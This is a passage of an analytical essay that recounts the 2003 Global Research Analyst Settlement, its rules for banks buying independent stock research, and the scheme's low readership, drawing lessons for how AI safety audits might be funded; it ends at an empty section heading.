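# What bank-funded independent stock research teaches about paying for AI safety audits

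## Why regulators wanted stock research that banks did not control, up to 2003

People who buy shares and people who rely on AI systems both need honest judgments of things they cannot easily inspect. In both cases, the party that has the information and the money to pay for a judgment benefits when that judgment is favorable. In the late 1990s, American investment banks published recommendations on the shares of companies whose business they were trying to win. US regulators investigated, and in April 2003 ten banks agreed to the Global Research Analyst Settlement. An unusual term required the banks to buy stock research from firms that did no investment banking and offer it to their own customers for five years.

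AI developers that hire their own evaluators create a similar, but not identical, conflict of interest. A bank's analyst judged another company, and the bias came from the fees that company might pay the bank. An AI developer pays for a judgment of its own product, so the pressure on the evaluator to be favorable is, if anything, more direct.

An independent evaluation of an AI system is a test of the model, or a check of its developer's safety practices, by an outside body. It counts as an audit when that body checks the model or practices against a stated standard or claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, lists specialist assessment firms, non-profits, law and accounting firms, security testers and government bodies as possible auditors. It also calls for public registers of conflicts of interest and for waiting periods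 when staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. To fund evaluations, a developer could choose and pay its own evaluator, or several developers could pay into a fund that a separate body uses to hire evaluators. A government could also impose a compulsory levy on the industry, and insurers or governments could buy evaluations themselves.

### How banking fees reached the research department

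An analyst at an investment bank typically follows the companies in one industry, forecasts their earnings, and tells investors whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. This is called sell-side research, or more plainly, bank research. Investment bankers at the same firm earn fees by selling companies' new shares to investors (underwriting) and by advising on mergers.

Merrill Lynch's research department was not a profit center. According to NASD's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent*, the firm paid for research with revenue from its other businesses, including investment banking. NASD was the securities industry's self-regulatory body, and Merrill Lynch accepted the letter's findings without admitting or denying them. In November 2000, research managers asked every stock analyst to report what they had done for investment banking that year. Henry Blodget, who led internet research,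 listed more than 52 completed or potential deals and estimated that his group had worked on deals worth about $115 million in revenue to the firm over twelve months. Soon after joining, he had described one week's schedule as 85 percent banking and 15 percent research.

Other firms worked in much the same way. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets, examined nine firms that had underwritten many initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public. The SEC's acting chair reported the preliminary findings to Congress in *Conflicts of Interest Faced by Brokerage Firms and Their Research Analysts* (Unger 2001). At seven of the nine firms, investment bankers had a say in analysts' bonuses, and at one, the head of investment banking set the research department's entire bonus pool. Firms also usually covered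 the companies they underwrote. In 308 of the 317 IPOs that the staff checked, the underwriting firm published research on the company. Sixteen of 57 analysts had invested before the IPO in a company they later covered, and three of those sold shares at a profit while still telling the public to buy.

Unger also described two pressures on analysts that did not come from bankers, so separating analysts from bankers inside a bank would not remove either one. A mutual fund that held a stock could take its trading business elsewhere if an analyst downgraded the stock, and a company that disliked a report could stop talking to the analyst who wrote it.

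Few published ratings advised investors to sell. Investment Executive's *SEC warns against analyst conflicts of interest* reports an April 2001 speech in which Unger cited research finding that 99.1 percent of brokerage recommendations were "strong buy," "buy" or "hold." GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, cites a study in which buy recommendations at one point outnumbered sell recommendations by 35 to 1. These figures don't prove dishonesty, because analysts in a rising market may sincerely like the stocks they cover, and a company may pick a bank because its analyst already admires the company. Investigators needed analysts' private statements to show that they were publishing opinions they did not believe.

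### The investigations, 1999 to 2002

Donaldson (2003), in *Testimony Concerning Global Research Analyst Settlement*, dates the SEC's interest to the summer of 1999, when its staff worried that analysts who had become television celebrities were not telling viewers about their conflicts of interest. Examinations of brokerage firms followed. In the fall of 2001 the SEC asked NASD and the New York Stock Exchange to write new rules, and in May 2002 it approved rules that prohibited firms from tying analysts' pay to particular banking deals.

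By then New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, had moved ahead of the federal regulators. On April 8, 2002, he took Merrill Lynch to state court and filed dozens of exhibits, including internal e-mails in which analysts disparaged stocks that the firm was recommending. Merrill Lynch settled with him six weeks later for $100 million. The SEC announced a formal inquiry on April 25, jointly with Spitzer, other states, NASD and the exchange. Investigators read 30,000 e-mails from Merrill Lynch's internet group and more than 80,000 e-mails and other documents from Goldman Sachs, according to *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007).

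Regulators accused all ten banks of letting bankers influence analysts and of failing to supervise them. The other charges varied by bank, according to the SEC's fact sheet on the settlement. Regulators accused three banks (Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup's Salomon Smith Barney) of publishing fraudulent research, eight of publishing reports that made exaggerated claims or gave opinions without a reasonable basis, and five of making undisclosed payments for research. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges, and because they settled, the charges were never tested at trial.

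### Merrill Lynch and GoTo.com

The best-documented example involves GoTo.com, an internet advertising company. Merrill Lynch gave each stock two ratings, one for the next twelve months and one for the longer term, on a scale from 1 (buy) through 3 (neutral) to 5 (sell). Between 1999 and 2001 it rated no internet stock a 5 and only one a 4.

In September 2000 Merrill Lynch won the job of placing shares in GoTo's European subsidiary with private investors, and in connection with that work it prepared to start covering GoTo. In November Blodget asked a junior analyst for an honest opinion. The analyst saw no reason to own the stock and thought it could fall. The analyst added that ordinary customers were losing their retirement savings because the firm did not want to anger GoTo's finance chief, and that "the whole idea that we are independent from banking is a big lie". Research managers wanted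 to open with a 3-2 rating, but a banker replied that he or she understood the strategy to be a 3-1 as soon as the share price reached $10. The price passed $10 the following week, and Merrill Lynch published a 3-1 on January 11, 2001. That day a client asked Blodget what was so interesting about GoTo apart from banking fees, and he replied "nothin".

The analysts raised the rating to 2-1 in April, when the shares were at $11.57. On May 6, with the price near $22, Blodget told an institutional client that the stock was "overdone". Merrill Lynch's published reports of May 22 and 23 still recommended it. On May 25, GoTo's executives told a Merrill Lynch banker that they were leaning toward another firm for their next share sale. Within hours an analyst drafted a downgrade, and Blodget approved it with an obscenity. Merrill Lynch published the downgrade on June 6, the morning GoTo announced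 its underwriters, which did not include Merrill Lynch.

NASD treated the January and May reports as fraudulent because they contradicted what the analysts were writing in private. An outside reader had little chance of noticing. The long-term rating the banker wanted in January was one notch away from the one the research managers chose. Professional clients who e-mailed Blodget got a franker answer than the firm's retail customers got in print.

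### What the banks agreed to pay and to change

The ten banks agreed to pay $1,387.5 million, which regulators rounded to $1.4 billion.

| Purpose | Amount ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | 487.5 | 35% |
| Repayment of gains from the alleged misconduct | 387.5 | 28% |
| Independent research for the banks' customers | 432.5 | 31% |
| Investor education | 80.0 | 6% |

The penalties and repayment in the table add up to $875 million, but the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*, which announced a judge's approval in October 2003, gives a total of $894 million. The higher total includes $15 million from Jack Grubman, Salomon Smith Barney's telecommunications analyst, and $4 million from Blodget. Both men also accepted permanent bars from the securities industry. Two more firms, Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners, settled in August 2004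 on substantially the same terms.

Independent research took nearly a third of the settlement money. Salomon Smith Barney owed $400 million, including $75 million for independent research over five years, according to the SEC's release on its case (2003). The settlement barred banks from claiming tax deductions or insurance payouts for the penalties, but not for the research payments. Donaldson told senators that his staff had never accepted lower penalties in return for larger research payments.

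Regulators addressed the conflict in two ways. One was to separate research from investment banking so that the banks' own research would be honest. Banks had to put the two in physically separate departments with separate budgets and reporting lines. Bankers could have no say in analysts' pay or in which companies analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help pitch for banking business. An independent monitor at each bank would check compliance after eighteen months.

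Regulators required banks to buy independent research on the assumption that bank research might stay conflicted whatever the rules said. Each bank report now had to warn of possible conflicts on its first page, and each bank had to provide its customers with research from at least three independent firms, chosen by an outsider called the independent consultant. The SEC said the purpose was to give individual investors access to objective advice.

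### Whether biased research cost investors money

Donaldson told the Senate that investors lost far more after the market bubble burst than the settlement could repay. Economists disagreed about how much of that loss came from biased research. The size of that share affects how much it was worth spending on a remedy.

Biased ratings may have done investors little harm. If professional investors know that analysts inflate their ratings, and trade with that in mind, the share price already allows for the bias, and somebody who buys on an inflated rating still pays roughly the right price. GAO cites several empirical studies that support this argument. It also cites the economist Erik Sirri, who argued in 2004 that the SEC's cases had not established a clear connection between the analysts' conflicts and investors' losses. He noted that the judge in private litigation against one of the banks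 had found that the plaintiffs' lawyers could not show that the research had caused their clients' losses. The GoTo case also gives this view some support, because a customer who bought at around $10 when Merrill Lynch published its first report could have sold for more than twice as much in late May.

De Franco and colleagues studied 50 periods between 1999 and 2002 in which analysts at the settling banks had, according to regulators, misled the public about a particular stock. They treated small trades as those of individual investors and large trades as those of institutions, calculated each group's daily net purchases, and followed the price to the end of the period. Individuals lost about $2.2 billion and institutions about $845 million, although institutions did most of the trading. Institutions' share of ownership in the affected companies also fell by 4.8 percentage points, but did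 not change significantly at matched companies of similar size and ratings.

In 16 cases where analysts had privately given selected clients a negative view, institutional ownership fell by 10.7 points, more than double the average. A general retreat from technology stocks would not explain this larger drop, which links the selling to what the analysts knew.

The $2.2 billion figure deserves less weight. Trade size is an imperfect guide to who is trading, as the paper acknowledges. The figure also counts the whole fall in price of shares that individuals bought during these periods, so it does not estimate what honest research would have saved them. Adjusting for overall market movements lowers it only to about $2.0 billion, but that adjustment does not remove losses from bad news about a company, which can lower its share price whatever analysts write.

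The two bodies of evidence can both be right. Prices may adjust for the routine optimism in thousands of ratings and still be wrong for a few dozen stocks where analysts were hiding a negative opinion. Small investors probably lost money to professionals in those worst cases, but it is far less clear whether routine optimism cost them much.

### Four questions for anyone paying for an outside judgment

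The same four questions arise whether the thing under judgment is a company's shares or an AI model.

1. **Who chooses the evaluator?** Before 2003 the bank hired the analyst and set the analyst's pay. The settlement left the bill with the bank and moved the choice of independent research to the consultant. With AI, the choice could lie with the developer or with somebody else.
2. **Who has reason to read the result?** Professional investors could discount bank research or ask the analyst privately. Individual investors stood to gain most from a second opinion, provided they looked at it.
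3. **What rewards good work?** Merrill Lynch's analysts did better by helping to win deals. An independent firm selling to a bank under a court order had no deals to win, but it still needed a reason to be right.
4. **How long does the money last?** Banks had paid for research out of their continuing business. The settlement's money came with a five-year term, which the banks and the research firms knew from the start.

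## How banks were made to buy and distribute independent research, 2003 to 2004

According to the SEC's April 2003 fact sheet, each bank had to buy research from at least three independent firms for five years. It also had to announce the research on account statements, on the first page of its own reports and on its website, and its independent consultant had to report to regulators once a year.

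The rules for buying and distributing the research were in Section III of an addendum to each bank's court judgment. The State of Maine published the addendum for Bear Stearns, one of the ten banks. It strictly limited who could sell the research and who could choose it, but gave the bank much more freedom in how it presented the research to customers.

### What counted as independent research

A bank had to make reasonable efforts to offer independent research on the companies its own analysts covered, if the shares traded on a US exchange or Nasdaq. The minimum of three providers applied to the bank as a whole, so a company might have one independent report or none. If a provider dropped a company, the bank could keep publishing its own opinion as long as it promptly asked the consultant to find a replacement. If the bank stopped covering a company, it had to keep trying to supply independent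 research on it for another 18 months, so that customers who had bought on the bank's advice would still have research on the company.

An unaffiliated firm could write ordinary research reports or compile a survey of ratings and price targets from many sources. The survey could include other investment banks' ratings, because the definition required only that the sources also include firms with no banking business. The providers could not do any investment banking, and they could act as stockbrokers only if they did not compete directly and significantly with the bank.

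Within those limits, the consultant had seven criteria to apply, according to the State of Maine's copy:

- the provider's conflicts of interest, real or apparent;
- the value of having several opinions on some companies, such as those the bank had underwritten;
- whether the provider had enough other clients and revenue to be independent of the bank;
- how useful the research was to customers, including whether it gave ratings and price targets and whether customers actually used it;
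- the accuracy of the provider's past work, including work done under the settlement;
- the experience and reputation of its staff;
- cost, given that the money had to last five years.

The accuracy criterion let a consultant drop a provider whose work was poor, but Section III did not link a provider's payment to its accuracy. The settlement did require the pay of the banks' own analysts to depend in significant part on the quality and accuracy of their research. It also required each bank to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter, and Section III had no matching rule for the independent firms.

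The revenue criterion also had a gap, because it covered only a provider's dependence on a single bank. A research firm that sold to five of the ten banks might not depend on any one of them but still rely heavily on money that would stop on a known date.

### The consultant's powers and fees

The bank, the SEC's staff, NASD, the New York Stock Exchange, New York's attorney general and the president of the state securities regulators' association all had to accept each consultant. In the first version of the deal, the regulators would choose the consultants. AccountAbility's *$1.4 Billion Global Settlement Includes Penalties and Funds for Investors* (2002) carried their December 2002 announcement of those terms. The final terms let the bank veto the appointment. The consultant had to consult the bank about purchases but had final authority over them.

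The consultant could not have had a significant financial relationship with the bank in the previous three years, and could not have one for three years afterwards. Regulators had to approve the fee arrangement. The bank had to cover the consultant against lawsuits over decisions made in good faith. In return, the bank did not have to supervise the research, comment on it or take responsibility for it, and could tell customers so.

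Each year the consultant had to report to regulators on the choice of providers, the research bought, its cost and the consultant's own fees. The reports did not have to cover accuracy or readership, although several consultants included readership.

On November 14, 2003, two weeks after Judge William Pauley approved the settlement, the SEC (2003) announced consultants for nine of the ten banks. The SEC added Morgan Stanley's consultant in an updated list in April 2004. J.P. Morgan's consultant was Laura Unger, the former SEC acting chair who had testified to Congress in 2001.

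Banks paid their consultants' fees on top of the research money. The SEC's *Final Judgment as to Defendant Lehman Brothers Inc* required the bank to set aside $25 million for research and another $1.25 million for its consultant's fees and costs over five years. Any of the $1.25 million left at the end would go back to Lehman. UBS also owed $25 million for research, and in the first two years it paid its consultant $1.6 million, more than Lehman had to set aside for all five. That covered about 3,700 hours, or roughly $430 an hour.

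The UBS figure comes from *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*, a November 2005 post on the blog Crossing Wall Street that relayed a news account of the consultants' first reports. Morgan Stanley's consultant earned $1.2 million in 18 months, and Merrill Lynch's earned nearly $1 million for almost 2,000 hours. Each of those two banks owed $75 million for research, three times as much as UBS. The fees up to then came to about 6 percent of UBS's five-year research budget and under 2 percent of each of the other two banks' budgets. Much of the early work was probably the same at every bank, because each consultant had to interview research firms and negotiate contracts whatever the size of the budget. Ten consultants were doing this separately, often with the same firms.

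### What banks had to tell customers, and what they could leave unsaid

A broker who phoned a customer to suggest buying a share had to mention on the call that the customer could get free independent research on the company. The written confirmation of any resulting trade had to show the bank's own rating alongside the independent ratings, and regular account statements had to show the same ratings for every covered company whose shares the customer held. The bank also had to put a general notice in its account statements, in its research reports and on its website.

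These duties had exceptions. Institutions with at least $10 million invested received no spoken notice, no ratings on confirmations and no ratings on statements unless they asked for them. The rules on calls and ratings also did not cover accounts in which the customer had given someone else authority to trade. For other customers, the spoken notice and the ratings on confirmations were required only for trades that the broker had suggested. A customer who ordered a share without the broker's suggestion would see the independent rating only later, on an account statement.

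Donaldson said in his Senate testimony that the banks would have to provide independent research whenever they solicited customers to buy shares that their analysts covered, but the addendum required only that the broker say the research existed. The suggested wording was a single sentence offering the research on a website, by phone or through the broker, and the bank could use its own words instead. A broker could comply by reading the sentence quickly and moving on to the reasons for buying.

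The addendum required the bank to deliver independent research by means equivalent to those it used for its own reports. If a customer normally received the bank's reports by e-mail, the independent reports had to be available by e-mail too, unless the customer agreed to something else. Brokers did not have to discuss the independent report, explain why it disagreed with the bank's, or bring it up a second time. Section III set no readership target and no penalty for low readership.

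Lehman also had little financial reason to care whether clients used the independent research. Its judgment capped its spending on the research at $25 million, and any money unspent after five years would go half to NASD and half to the New York Stock Exchange for their enforcement work. Lehman therefore could not save money by discouraging use or earn any by encouraging it. Brokers who promoted the research would have been promoting opinions that might contradict their own firm's.

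### The money, bank by bank

Sources quote three different totals for the research payments. All three are correct, but for different dates and different sets of banks.

| Bank | December 2002 ($ million) | April 2003 ($ million) | August 2004 ($ million) | Average per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | 75 | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Morgan Stanley | 75 | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Salomon Smith Barney (Citigroup) | 75 | 75 | 75 | 15 |
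| Credit Suisse First Boston | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Goldman Sachs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Bear Stearns | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| J.P. Morgan | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Lehman Brothers | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| UBS Warburg | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Deutsche Bank | 25 | – | 25 | 5 |
| Piper Jaffray | – | 7.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Thomas Weisel Partners | – | – | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **450** | **432.5** | **460** | **92** |

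The December 2002 column comes from the agreement in principle that AccountAbility reproduced, and the April 2003 column comes from the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). Nine banks have the same amount in both columns. The April total is $17.5 million lower because it leaves out Deutsche Bank's $25 million and adds Piper Jaffray's $7.5 million.

Deutsche Bank rejoined the settlement in August 2004 and agreed to pay its original $25 million for independent research. Thomas Weisel Partners joined with $2.5 million, raising the total from $432.5 million to $460 million. Deutsche Bank also paid $7.5 million for failing to hand over e-mail promptly, which had delayed the investigation of the bank by more than a year, according to Investment Executive's *Deutsche Bank Securities to pay US$87.5 million to settle SEC probe*.

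The ten banks' obligation averaged $86.5 million a year, and the twelve banks' averaged $92 million. The ten banks had spent nearly $74 million by mid-2005, about a year after distribution began. Three banks accounted for almost half of the twelve banks' $460 million total.

The amounts banks had to pay for research did not match the seriousness of the charges against them. Regulators accused Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney, but not Morgan Stanley, of publishing fraudulent or exaggerated reports, yet each of the three owed $75 million for research. That was 60 percent of Morgan Stanley's total settlement payment and 19 percent of Salomon Smith Barney's.

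### The argument over the scheme in May 2003

Donaldson called the purchase requirement innovative and forward-looking. He linked it to the quarterly publication of analysts' forecasts, which he expected private services to turn into report cards so that customers could compare the accuracy of different banks' research. His argument depended on customers wanting to pick shares and doing it better with more sources and a way to judge them.

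The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of outside experts that comments on financial regulation, rejected that assumption a week after the settlement. In *Enforcement Settlement with Wall Street Investment Firms* (2003), it accepted that many small investors had relied on bank analysts, but said the research provisions rested on "the false premise" that small investors can and should beat the market by choosing individual stocks. It argued that academic studies gave little or no support to the idea that many individuals could do so consistently, even with professional recommendations, and that they would do better to spread their money across the market. The committee predicted a significant waste of resources, and it took the research purchases as a sign that regulators did not fully trust their own separation rules.

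This objection is hard to answer if the research was meant to help customers beat the market, given the committee's evidence. But the settlement came out of cases like GoTo.com, in which a bank recommended a share that its analysts disparaged in private. Customers in that position needed only an opinion from someone with no reason to hide bad news, and regulators could have defended the scheme on that narrower ground.

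The committee could still have replied that a customer who owned the whole market would lose little from one misleading report and would need no second opinion. The scheme also paid for more ratings and price targets, the kind of advice the committee thought small investors should ignore, and did not ask providers to look for misleading ratings. The committee had the stronger argument on value for money. But many customers would keep buying individual shares whatever economists advised, and the committee's statement offered them little except investor education.

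Senator Richard Shelby raised a different doubt when he opened the Senate Banking Committee's May 7 hearing, recorded in *The Impact of the Global Settlement* (2004). He feared the banks would treat the payments as a cost of doing business. Citigroup's $400 million payment was less than 4 percent of the $10.5 billion it had earned from investment banking between 1999 and 2001. Its $75 million for independent research was about 0.7 percent of those earnings.

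Shelby also doubted that the separation rules could end the conflict of interest. Research departments made no profit of their own, so banking revenue would still help to pay analysts after the two departments were separated. He was talking about the settlement as a whole, but his point strengthens the case for outside research. If a bank's analysts would always have some reason to please its banking clients, customers needed advice from someone the bank didn't pay. But under the settlement, the banks paid for the outside research too, and only for five years.

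### The firms the consultants chose

The consultants announced most of their choices in the spring of 2004. Morningstar, best known for rating mutual funds, was one of two suppliers that did particularly well. It signed agreements with Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Piper Jaffray and Citigroup's Smith Barney. In its announcement, carried in Finextra's *Morningstar to provide independent stock research to five investment banks*, Morningstar offered full reports and ratings on 1,430 stocks and said the consultants had chosen it after extensive interviews.

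The other supplier was BNY Jaywalk, a platform that gathered the work of about 100 independent research firms. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, UBS and Merrill Lynch all used it. WatersTechnology's *Independence Day* found the choice unsurprising, because Jaywalk had distributed independent research since well before the scandal and offered many providers in one place. A consultant who needed at least three providers and coverage of every company on a bank's list could mostly meet those requirements with one contract. Eight of the ten banks had signed with Morningstar, Jaywalk or, in Merrill Lynch's case, both.

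Morgan Stanley's consultant chose neither. Financial Planning's *Morgan Stanley Taps Independent Research* lists eight firms, including the large ratings company Standard & Poor's, established firms such as Argus Research and Zacks Investment Research, and smaller ones such as Alpha Equity Research, Fulcrum Global Partners and IPOfinancial.com. The rules allowed very different selections but did not ensure that customers of different banks would see different opinions. A Morningstar report could reach customers of half the banks.

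When regulators wrote the terms for Deutsche Bank later that year, they allowed practices the first ten banks had already adopted. Under the SEC's version of the addendum, one contract with a consolidator such as Jaywalk could satisfy the three-provider rule if it gave access to at least three independent firms. The consultant would choose which independent ratings appeared on confirmations and statements, and if the bank showed only one rating, it could not be a consensus of many analysts. Deutsche Bank could also send institutions one written notice a year instead of a notice on every trade.

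American Banker's *Regulators' Research Deal to Become Industry Norm?* quoted a commentator named Abuaf, who thought the settlement would encourage people to start research firms and push smaller investment banks to offer independent research even though they were not required to. He expected firms with an established reputation, such as Morningstar and Standard & Poor's, to gain most. The consultants' early choices fit this last prediction. The criteria favored established firms because they rewarded a track record, a broad client base and wide coverage, all of which a new firm would have struggled to show.

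### Merrill Lynch, from the obligation to the website

The settlement required Merrill Lynch to spend $75 million on independent research over five years. The court entered its judgment on October 31, 2003, and within two weeks the SEC announced Bridget Macaskill as Merrill's consultant. She had until the following summer to choose research firms and agree on terms with them.

In May 2004 Merrill Lynch became the fourth bank to announce its plans. According to Integrity Research's *Morningstar and Jaywalk get a big win*, Macaskill chose Morningstar and, reportedly, 20 of the firms on the Jaywalk platform. This was Morningstar's first contract under the settlement, and the company was preparing an initial public offering of about $100 million.

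The addendum gave banks 270 days from the judgment to start distributing the research. Counting from the day after the judgment, that period ended on July 27, 2004, but the industry worked to July 26, the deadline given in WatersTechnology's *Banks Choose Independent Providers*. *Future of Independent Research* (2004), a commentary posted on July 27, also treated the rules as having taken effect the day before. The five-year requirement therefore ran to late July 2009. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel started later. The SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) dates their judgments to September 2004, and Deutsche Bank's terms allowed another 180 days, which put its start in early 2005.

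Merrill Lynch posted the independent reports on a website. By the middle of 2005 it had spent $13 million on them, a little less than the $15 million a year its obligation implied. A customer who held shares in a company Merrill Lynch covered now saw the firm's rating and any independent ratings together on the account statement. To learn why an independent analyst disagreed with Merrill Lynch's analyst, the customer had to go to the website, phone for a copy of the report or ask the broker who had recommended the shares.

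## Who used the research, 2004 to 2009

Few customers seem to have taken that last step. The consultants had to file their first annual reports with Judge Pauley by October 31, 2005. Shortly before then, several of them told Institutional Investor, for its investigation of how the settlement was working, *Settling for Nothing*, that people were reading the research, but they declined to give statistics. Some statistics that came out a few weeks later showed low use.

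The SEC's archived list of settlement documents, *Spotlight on The Global Research Analyst Settlement*, does not include the consultants' reports. A news account that the blog Crossing Wall Street relayed that November brought their contents to a wider public. The blogger, Eddy Elfenbein, was mocking the scheme, but the figures came from the consultants, who had chosen the research and had no obvious reason to understate its readership. The account described usage at four of the ten banks.

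| Bank | Spending on the research to mid-2005 | Usage reported by the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch | $13 million | Little feedback from investors, but reports apparently used "extensively" |
| Credit Suisse First Boston | Nearly $10 million | 10,000 website hits, mostly by the bank's own brokers; 110 retail customers in the first year |
| Goldman Sachs | $8 million | 408 unique visitors in July 2004; monthly high of about 722 in 2005 |
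| Lehman Brothers | Not given | Under 1 percent of hits to the bank's website |

Lehman's consultant, Mark Fichtel, wrote that use by individual investors was "not as high as one might have thought it would be".

The four banks measured different things, so their figures can't be added or ranked. Lehman's percentage depends on how much other traffic its website had, and the account gives no total. Goldman's count of 408 visitors probably covers only a few days, because the scheme began in the last week of that July, although Elfenbein treated the count as a normal month's readership. The peak of 722 is a better guide to a full month, but Goldman did not separate customers from its own staff. Merrill Lynch gave no count, and the account does not explain how the bank's consultant, Bridget Macaskill, knew that people were using the reports extensively.

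### The cost of a reader at Credit Suisse First Boston

Credit Suisse First Boston is the only bank for which the account gives both a cost and a number of retail readers. The cost was nearly $10 million for 110 customers, or about $90,000 each. That figure overstates the waste in several ways.

The figure leaves out the brokers, who accounted for most of the 10,000 hits. Even if every hit led to a conversation with a different customer, the cost would fall to about $1,000 per customer, which is still a lot for one opinion on one stock. The figure also leaves out customers who never visited the website but received the reports by mail or saw the ratings on their account statements.

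The bank's consultant, Patricia Chadwick, attributed the low number to the bank's relatively small retail business. Without knowing how many retail customers the bank had, we can't tell whether 110 was a small share of them. The cost of the research hardly depended on how many people read it, so if 110,000 customers had opened the same reports, the cost would have been about $90 each.

Chadwick's explanation is also relevant to Goldman Sachs and Lehman, which Institutional Investor described as having little or no retail business. The three banks that published any count of website use therefore had relatively few individual customers. The counts leave out the banks with large networks of brokers serving the public, such as Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. Morgan Stanley alone had more than 10,000 sales representatives. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to readership at the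 banks that served most of the intended readers.

They do point to a flaw in how regulators divided the obligation. Credit Suisse First Boston, Goldman Sachs and Lehman together owed $125 million for independent research, or 27 percent of the twelve banks' total. If the aim was to protect small investors, regulators placed a good part of the obligation on banks that served few of them.

### A survey with a higher number

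In April 2005, nine months after distribution began, Standard & Poor's commissioned a poll of 1,032 people with at least $50,000 in stocks, Investment Executive reported. Forty percent had not heard of the settlement. Among customers of the settling banks, about 60 percent said they got stock research from their brokerage firm, and 62 percent of that group said the research came from an independent source. Multiplying those percentages suggests that about 37 percent of the banks' customers believed they were receiving independent research.

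That is far more than 110 people or 1 percent of hits. Part of the gap comes from what the poll asked. Institutional Investor cited the same 62 percent as the share who used the independent research, but according to Investment Executive, they had only said where their research came from. A customer could have answered yes after seeing an outside rating on an account statement or hearing a broker mention one. The poll is decent evidence that the research reached some people who didn't visit a website, but weak evidence that they read it.

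Standard & Poor's also had a stake, because it sold research to several of the banks under the settlement. It used the results to argue that banks and regulators should help customers understand and compare research reports, which would have suited its business. Its stake doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some of them reflected badly on the scheme. More than a third of the customers who got research from a settling bank did not think any of it was independent, although all of those banks had to offer independent research.

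### Almost no figures after 2005

Only one usage figure from a later report appears to be public. In *Unbiased stock info may get scarcer*, a radio report broadcast as the payments were about to end, Scott (2009) cited the Wall Street Journal's finding that just 16 retail investors had opened the reports on Credit Suisse's website in one year. Scott did not say which year. If it came after the first year, readership had fallen by about 85 percent from an already very low level, assuming the bank counted the same way both times.

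Credit Suisse was also failing to post much of the research. FINRA, the industry regulator that took over NASD's work in 2007, found that the bank had posted some reports late, starting as early as 2004, and had posted others on companies it did not cover. From April to September 2007, it failed to make 32,500 required reports available. Stempel reported for Reuters that FINRA fined the bank $275,000 and that the bank consented to the findings without admitting wrongdoing. The fine came to less than $9 per missing report, even though it also covered the other failures. A gap that large could more easily last six months because almost nobody visited the website, though some customers may also have looked for a report, found nothing and given up.

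The consultants had to keep reporting every year, so regulators' files probably contain more figures, but later official reviews did not publish them. When GAO compared the settlement's terms with industry rules in 2012, it left out the independent research provisions because they were no longer in effect. The public evidence on readership for the last four of the scheme's five years is therefore a single figure from a bank with few retail customers, plus the opinions of people in the business.

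### Why so few customers looked

Banks had little reason to advertise a rival's opinion, and the notice rules let a broker comply with one sentence. Time (2009) reported that the banks, unlike the discount broker Charles Schwab, never made much effort to tell customers about the research or its value. Wachovia was outside the settlement but had offered outside research for six years, and one of its managers told American Banker that too many firms were doing "just enough" to comply. He was talking about his competitors, but his description is consistent with the banks' incentives.

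Regulators do not seem to have pushed the banks very hard either. They met quarterly with the banks to follow the scheme's progress. One attendee told Institutional Investor that the New York attorney general's office sent a different lawyer each time, and that the lawyers never spoke.

The best evidence that poor promotion mattered comes from the Standard & Poor's poll. Of the settling banks' customers who said they received independent research, only 40 percent knew they could get it at any time, so low use by the rest doesn't show that they didn't want it. The Schwab comparison is weaker evidence. Time gave no readership figures for Schwab, and a discount broker's customers mostly choose their own stocks, so they would probably have read more research than Merrill Lynch's customers even if both firms had promoted it equally.

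The supply of free research was another possible reason. Before the terms were final, the finance professor Jeremy Siegel complained in Knowledge at Wharton's *What's Wrong with Spitzer's Solution to Analyst Bias* that Wall Street already produced too much of it. Elfenbein thought the best independent research was free on the web, though he was a stock blogger and had an interest in saying so. American Banker's reporting partly supports them. The brokerage TD Waterhouse said it had supplied independent research for 25 years, and in July 2004 Fidelity expanded its offering to eight outside providers.

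But Fidelity said it did this because customers had asked for a wider range, so some individual investors did want more opinions. They were probably the ones who liked to pick their own stocks, and many would already have had accounts at firms like Fidelity. The abundance of free research is therefore a good explanation of why the settlement attracted few new readers among them. It does less to explain the behavior of a customer who held a stock on a Merrill Lynch broker's advice and saw a worse independent rating printed next to the bank's on an account statement. That customer had a specific reason to look further, and a free article elsewhere would not have removed it.

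Or perhaps most customers did not want to read about stocks. Barbara Roper, who directed investor protection at the Consumer Federation of America, told Institutional Investor that very few individuals read research reports and traded on them, though as an advocate for small investors she had reason to say the opposite. Brokers interviewed in 2004 said clients lost interest as soon as the subject came up.

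If Roper was right, the usage figures lack a benchmark. None of the published accounts compares how many customers opened the independent reports with how many opened the bank's own. If Credit Suisse First Boston's retail customers rarely looked at its in-house research either, the figure of 110 readers would be weak evidence about independent research in particular.

The consultants did try to make the reports easier to read. In the Los Angeles Times' *Brokers Set to Pass Along Advice From Outsiders*, Macaskill said she had asked research firms used to writing for professionals to shorten and simplify their work. Michael Dritz, UBS's consultant, negotiated for the same layout as the bank's own reports. Customers' unfamiliarity with the providers may have been harder to fix. Respondents to the Standard & Poor's poll tended to choose research by the provider's reputation, trustworthiness and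 general quality more than by its stock-picking record. Lehman's customers got reports from 34 firms, and in the first year Fichtel replaced the provider for about a third of the stocks. A customer who looked up the same company twice might have found reports from two different providers, neither well known.

On this evidence, weak promotion and weak demand both seem to have kept readership low, but no one can say how much each contributed. Separating the two effects would have required at least one settling bank to promote the research energetically, so that its readership could be compared with the other banks', and there is no sign that any bank tried.

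### Whether brokers were the real readers

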